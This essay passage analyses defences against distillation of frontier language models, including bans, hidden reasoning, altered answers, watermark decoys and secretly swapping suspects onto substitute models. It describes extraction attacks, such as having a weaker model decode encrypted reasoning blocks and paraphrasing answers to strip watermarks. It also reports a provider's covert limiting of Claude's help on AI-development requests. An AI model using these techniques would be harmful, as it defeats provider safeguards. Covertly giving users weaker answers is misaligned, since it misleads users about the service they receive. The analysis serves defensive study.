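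If the suspect moves to the new version within 24 hours of its release, the provider has little time to prepare a substitute. On release day the transcript contains no answers from the new version, so a substitute trained on it can only imitate older versions. If the provider adds the new version's answers to the training data, the substitute learns from pairs the suspect hasn't seen and can leak the new capability. If the provider waits for the suspect to collect some of those answers, the capability has already begun to leak. To withhold it entirely, the provider would have to switch the suspect's accounts to the substitute before the release. The substitute would then answer under the new model's name, though it was trained only on the old models' answers.

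## How does a substitute compare with bans, altered answers and open fallback models?

A provider can keep a new model from a suspect without training a substitute. It can close the account, hide part of every answer, change the answers so that a copy trained on them learns less, or openly give the suspect a weaker model. The options differ in what the provider has to know before it acts and in who is harmed when its suspicion is wrong.

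| Option | What the provider has to know | What still leaks | Cost to honest users | What the adversary learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Which accounts belong to the adversary | Everything sent to accounts the provider missed | Loss of the service for anyone wrongly banned | That the provider has caught the account |
| Hidden reasoning | Nothing about individual users | Final answers and summaries | Less insight into how the model reached an answer | Only the general policy |
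| Altered answers | Nothing, or which users to target | Most of the skill, in published tests | Somewhat worse answers | Little, unless it compares answers |
| Decoys | How the adversary is likely to train | The correct answers that surround the decoy | Usually small | Nothing until the copy misbehaves |
| Open fallback | Which accounts or requests look suspicious | The weaker model's own skills | A weaker model, with notice | That the provider is suspicious |
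| Undisclosed substitute | Which accounts to switch and what they have received | Nothing new about the protected model, if the provider trains only on the transcript and public material | A weaker model, without notice | Nothing until it notices the drop on hard tasks |

### Bans and blocked requests

A ban stops the leak through one account but leaves the others open. Anthropic now bans some accounts less than two hours after a campaign begins, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. At Alibaba's average rate of about 1.6 million exchanges a day, a campaign would still collect about 137,000 in two hours.

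A banned copier loses less if a new account can use what the old one collected. OpenAI sends customers the model's reasoning as an encrypted block, which their software returns with the next request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. Tom's Hardware reports that copiers took these blocks from one conversation and asked a model in another to write out the contents. In a paper dated August 2026, researchers described a related attack on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model, which returned it in plain text. The attack stopped working after they reported it to the companies.

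On several recent Claude models, only the account that produced a block of reasoning, or a linked account, can now use it. Anthropic says on its help pages that this makes it harder for copiers to move their collected conversations to new accounts after a ban. The August attack could also work on a substitute that can read the protected model's encrypted reasoning. The suspect could send it old blocks and ask for the contents, and the substitute would reveal material that was never in its training data.

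Early evidence suggests that Anthropic's new methods have cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%, according to the company's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026). Besides bans and the protection of reasoning blocks, the methods include usage caps, charges for blocked queries and a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, as The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes. The reduction is measured in reasoning tokens, according to the company's comments quoted in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, so it doesn't show how many ordinary answers copiers still collect.

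If the 99% reduction applied to all 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, about 1.5 million would still remain, and researchers have improved small models with only a few hundred well-chosen examples. Anthropic measured the reduction itself and, Clubic reports, doesn't know how long the defences will withstand new techniques. The company has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. The defences also affect honest customers. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when the model produced no answer, and several developers have had to change their software.

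Copiers that Anthropic shuts out may go to its competitors instead. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, and the pace rose significantly over the summer. That rise came before Anthropic announced its results, but Anthropic had introduced its measures gradually, so the timing doesn't show whether copiers moved from Claude to OpenAI's models. To show such a move, the companies would have to match copiers across their logs from before and after Anthropic's changes. No one has published such a comparison for OpenAI or Google.

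### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI has also focused on keeping its models' reasoning from copiers. In an internal test described in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier prompt. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For the reasoning behind the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). At a success rate of 0.2%, a million attempts would still yield about 2,000 pieces of reasoning, though OpenAI would presumably notice well before an attacker made that many.

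How much this protects depends on how much the reasoning adds to the answers every customer sees. OpenAI tested this by training two versions of a student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version was trained on the exact reasoning, and the other on what a customer receives (the final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the model's use of tools). The second version is close to a substitute, since it shows what someone could learn without privileged access.

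After the initial training, the version with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, OKDiario reports, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing OpenAI tested, and the other version did better with less. OpenAI still takes the results as a sign that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The results also suggest that a copier can gain much of that skill from summaries and final answers. A clear advantage of hiding the reasoning over training a substitute is that the provider can do it for every customer without identifying the adversary.

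### Altered answers

Other defences let the copier have full answers but try to make those answers poor training material. *DistillGuard* compared nine settings of these defences under the same conditions. The protected model was Qwen3-14B, and the copies started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each copy trained on answers to the same 10,000 prompts, of which 3,000 were about mathematics, 3,000 were about programming, and 4,000 were open-ended.

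The table shows the undefended case and five of the nine settings. Maths and programming scores are percentages, and the conversation score is out of ten. The last column gives the share of its own maths score that the protected model lost, a drop in quality that honest users would experience.

| Defence | Copy's maths | Copy's programming | Copy's conversation | Protected model's loss in maths |
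|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | none |
| A second model rewords the answers, medium strength | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 0% |
| A second model rewords the answers, full strength | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.9% |
| 30% of answers are deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 23.5% |
| Answers stop after 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 13.0% |
| Only the final result, without the working | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 83.9% |

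Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The maths test has 500 problems, so a score near 66% has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and two copies would need to differ by about 6 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The error is about the same for the 164 programming problems. By that standard, removing the working is the only defence that clearly hurt a copy's mathematics, and none of the nine clearly hurt its programming. Rewording may fail because a reworded answer is still correct, so the copy still learns the solution from it. Rewording did lower the score of the provider's own programs by 9 to 12%, probably because the rewording model introduced errors into the code.

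Part of the large measured effect of removing the working may be an artifact of the experiment. The protected model's own maths score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, although the software removed the working only after the model had completed its answers, which should have left correct results correct. The drop suggests that the software often lost the result or left it in a form that the grader couldn't read. If so, the copy trained on damaged answers, and a provider that hid the working without damaging the results would get less protection than the table implies but do less harm to its customers.

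*DistillGuard* rates each defence by dividing the copy's score by the score of an undefended copy. Like dividing a substitute's score by the protected model's, this gives no credit for keeping the copy close to where it started. Suppose the starting model scored 65% in maths. The undefended copy, at 67.8%, would have gained 2.8 points from the answers, and a defended copy at 66.6% would have gained only 1.6, so the defence would have removed 43% of the gain. But the ratio of the two scores would be 0.98, which suggests almost no protection. The paper doesn't give the starting model's score, so readers can't calculate the gap recovered from its results.

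The copier in these tests was also naive, asking each question once and training on every answer it received. According to the paper, a more careful copier could remove wrong answers by running the programs and checking the maths, or train its model to produce its own working from correct final results.

### Does a defence carry over from one attack to another?

A provider rarely knows how the adversary will use the answers. Liu and colleagues tested three ways of altering answers against three of the extraction methods in their benchmark, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the protected model and 1,000 queries per copy. The first alteration was antidistillation sampling, which Libon and colleagues also examined. The second, DOGe, adjusts the model's last layer, which turns its internal activity into words. The third, Trace Rewriting, has a model rewrite the complete answer before the provider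 sends it. The table gives the copies' average accuracy on six tests, in percent.

| Extraction method | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62 | 56.79 | 56.55 | 57.28 |
| QEDKS | 63.34 | 59.83 | 63.77 | 62.56 |
| SODA | 57.68 | 58.26 | 57.48 | 57.09 |

Only one of the nine combinations lowered the copy's score by more than about a point. Antidistillation sampling lowered QEDKS's score by 3.5 points, but it barely changed SeqKD's, and SODA did slightly better with it than without. Trace Rewriting lowered all three scores by less than one point each, which may be only variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the defenses affect the copying methods differently because the methods use the answers differently. For instance, QEDKS builds its own follow-up questions, while SODA trains on comparisons between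 the protected model's answers and the copy's.

In both benchmarks, altering answers did little to stop a copier, at least with the defences tested. But both used pairs of models from the Qwen family, and altered answers might hinder a copier more or less if it started from an unrelated model. Liu and colleagues don't report what their starting model or protected model scored on the six tests, so again the gap recovered can't be calculated. Both benchmarks also altered answers from the first query, whereas a suspect already has a transcript of accurate ones.

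An altered answer still carries information about the protected model, and a copier may recover that information by cleaning or rewriting the answer. A substitute trained only on the transcript and public material reveals nothing about the protected model beyond what the transcript already contains.

The provider could also alter only the answers to queries that look unusual. Adaptive misinformation, a defence for image classifiers, gives accurate answers to images that resemble the model's training data and wrong answers to the rest. A copier that asks natural questions avoids the wrong answers. Similarly, none of the detectors that Liu and colleagues tested flagged more than 5% of the batches of SeqKD's queries.

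### Decoys and stand-in models

A decoy gives the copier answers that have been altered to affect any model trained on them. HoneypotNet, another defence for image classifiers, changes the returned probabilities so that a copy trained on them acquires a hidden trigger. The provider can use the trigger to show that the copy came from its model, or to make the copy fail. The answers have to stay accurate enough for honest users, so a decoy doesn't stop the copier from learning the skill. Like QUEEN, HoneypotNet relies on probabilities, so it is of little use for text.

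Providers can plant signals in text too, but the signals often fail to reach the copy. Liu and colleagues tested three such methods, one of which, ADFP, detected no trace of its mark in copies made with SeqKD or SODA. Another, Radioactivity, gives the probability that its result would occur by chance if the copy had not trained on marked answers. It returned a probability of about 1 in 40 million for a copy made with QEDKS from unmarked answers, so a provider that relied on this test would have wrongly accused the copier of training on marked text.

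Checking whether released models were derived from the protected model worked no better. DuFFin compares how a suspect model and the protected model answer a set of test questions. It should have scored the three extracted copies higher than four unrelated models, but it did so in only 2 of the 12 possible comparisons, fewer than the 6 expected by chance.

Copiers can also rewrite the answers to remove a signal, though this can lower their copies' scores. When Liu and colleagues translated marked answers into French and back, copies trained on the result scored between 48.6% and 51.1%, compared with 58.3% for a copy trained on unmarked answers in their original wording.

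MISLEADER comes closer to a substitute, because its users receive answers from a group of stand-in models. It trains them to agree with the protected model on ordinary queries and to be hard to copy, much as BODAME does with a single surrogate. Since every user gets the same stand-ins, the provider doesn't have to identify suspects. But the stand-ins' answers can leak anything they learned from the protected model. A substitute trained on the transcript avoids that leak, but it requires a correct list of suspects.

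### The cost of mistaken suspicion

Adversaries are rare among a large provider's customers, so even an accurate detector flags many honest customers. Suppose 2,000 of 1,000,000 accounts are adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It flags 1,800 adversarial accounts and 998 honest ones, so about 36% of the flagged accounts are honest.

| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Honest users flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are honest |
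|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,980 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 998 | 36% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 5% |

The share of flagged accounts that are honest also depends on how common adversaries are. If 20,000 of the million accounts were adversaries, the same detector would flag 18,000 of them and 980 honest users, so only 5% of the flagged accounts would be honest.

Anthropic claims a false-positive rate of under 0.1% for its classifier, but that figure can't go directly into this calculation because it probably counts requests, not accounts. Clubic reports Anthropic's acknowledgement that some legitimate requests may be rejected, which suggests this reading. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.1% of requests at random, an honest customer who sent 1,000 would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block. One blocked request is a nuisance, but a provider that moved accounts to a substitute after a single flag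 would soon be serving the substitute to most of its heavy users.

Published tests of detectors are far too small to establish rates this low. Liu and colleagues checked their three detectors for false alarms on four batches of 50 ordinary queries. One detector flagged one of the four batches, a false-positive rate of 25%, and the other two flagged none. Even with no false alarms in four batches, the true rate could still be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 batches with no false alarms.

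The harm from wrongly flagging a customer depends on what the provider does next. Suppose it switches all 2,798 flagged accounts to a substitute that solves 58% of hard tasks where the protected model solves 80%. If each of the 998 honest users sends 50 such tasks a week, they get about 11,000 more failures a week in total. A wrongly banned customer loses all access at once, but knows it and can complain, which alerts the provider to the detector's mistake. Customers with an undisclosed substitute may blame their own prompts, so the failures can continue for months without the provider learning of the mistake.

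A second check before the switch greatly reduces the share of honest users among those switched. If it used separate evidence, such as payment records, and confirmed 95% of the flagged adversaries but only 5% of the flagged honest users, 1,710 adversaries and about 50 honest users would remain. The honest share would fall from 36% to about 3%. However, the check delays the switch, and the adversary continues to collect answers from the protected model in the meantime.

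### Should the provider tell the user?

The argument for switching models secretly is that banned copiers move to new accounts, where they get answers from the protected model until the provider finds them again. A copier that hasn't noticed the switch stays where the provider can watch it, and spends money on answers from which it learns little. This advantage lasts only until the copier tests the service on hard tasks, which a large campaign can do within hours.

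With a substitute, however, an innocent customer may pay for one model and receive another. Anthropic has already tried and abandoned a form of undisclosed restriction. In June 2026 the blogger Willison (2026) pointed out a passage in the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the models and their safeguards. Anthropic had limited Claude's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, such as how to build their training systems. Its stated aim was to avoid accelerating those most willing to break its terms of use, which forbid using Claude to develop competing models. Willison found the passage through a post by Jonathon Ready, who complained in its title that users would never know if Claude stopped helping them.

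Willison records that Anthropic had apologised by the next day. The company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, and Anthropic had chosen it to release the model quickly with very few false positives. It now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and accepted that users should be able to see which safeguards are in place and why. The same reasoning would apply to a secret substitute, which also depends on the user not knowing there is anything to probe. A substitute goes further in one respect, because it replaces the model for every request from the account, not only for requests on one subject.

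OpenAI's stated policy for cybersecurity provides for blocking suspicious or clearly harmful requests or sending them to less capable models, according to IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle*. A provider could announce a similar policy for extraction. A general statement in the terms of use would give honest customers some warning without telling a particular suspect that it had been caught. A notice on each affected answer would be fairer to customers flagged by mistake, who could then appeal, but it would alert the adversary as surely as a ban.

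Consumer law also favours disclosure. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, which can include omitting a fact that matters to the buyer. Presenting a substitute's answer under the protected model's name could count as deceptive. The European Union's Directive 2019/770 requires a digital service sold to consumers to match its contract. A provider can change an ongoing service only for a valid reason set out in the contract, and it must inform the consumer clearly. If the change leaves the consumer more than slightly worse off, they can generally end the contract. The directive does not cover business customers, who buy much of the access to these models and would have to rely mainly on their contracts. A copier that had broken the terms of use would be in a poor position to complain, but a customer flagged by mistake would not.

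A provider that is willing to announce the switch has little reason to train a substitute. It can send the suspect to an older model that it already sells to everyone, whose answers the suspect could buy anyway, or to a model that anyone can download, whose answers reveal nothing about the protected one. Both are available immediately and need no transcript. Training on the transcript mainly makes the substitute agree more closely with the old answers, which is worth the effort only if the provider wants the switch to go unnoticed. Using a substitute to measure past leakage raises none of these difficulties, because no customer receives its answers.
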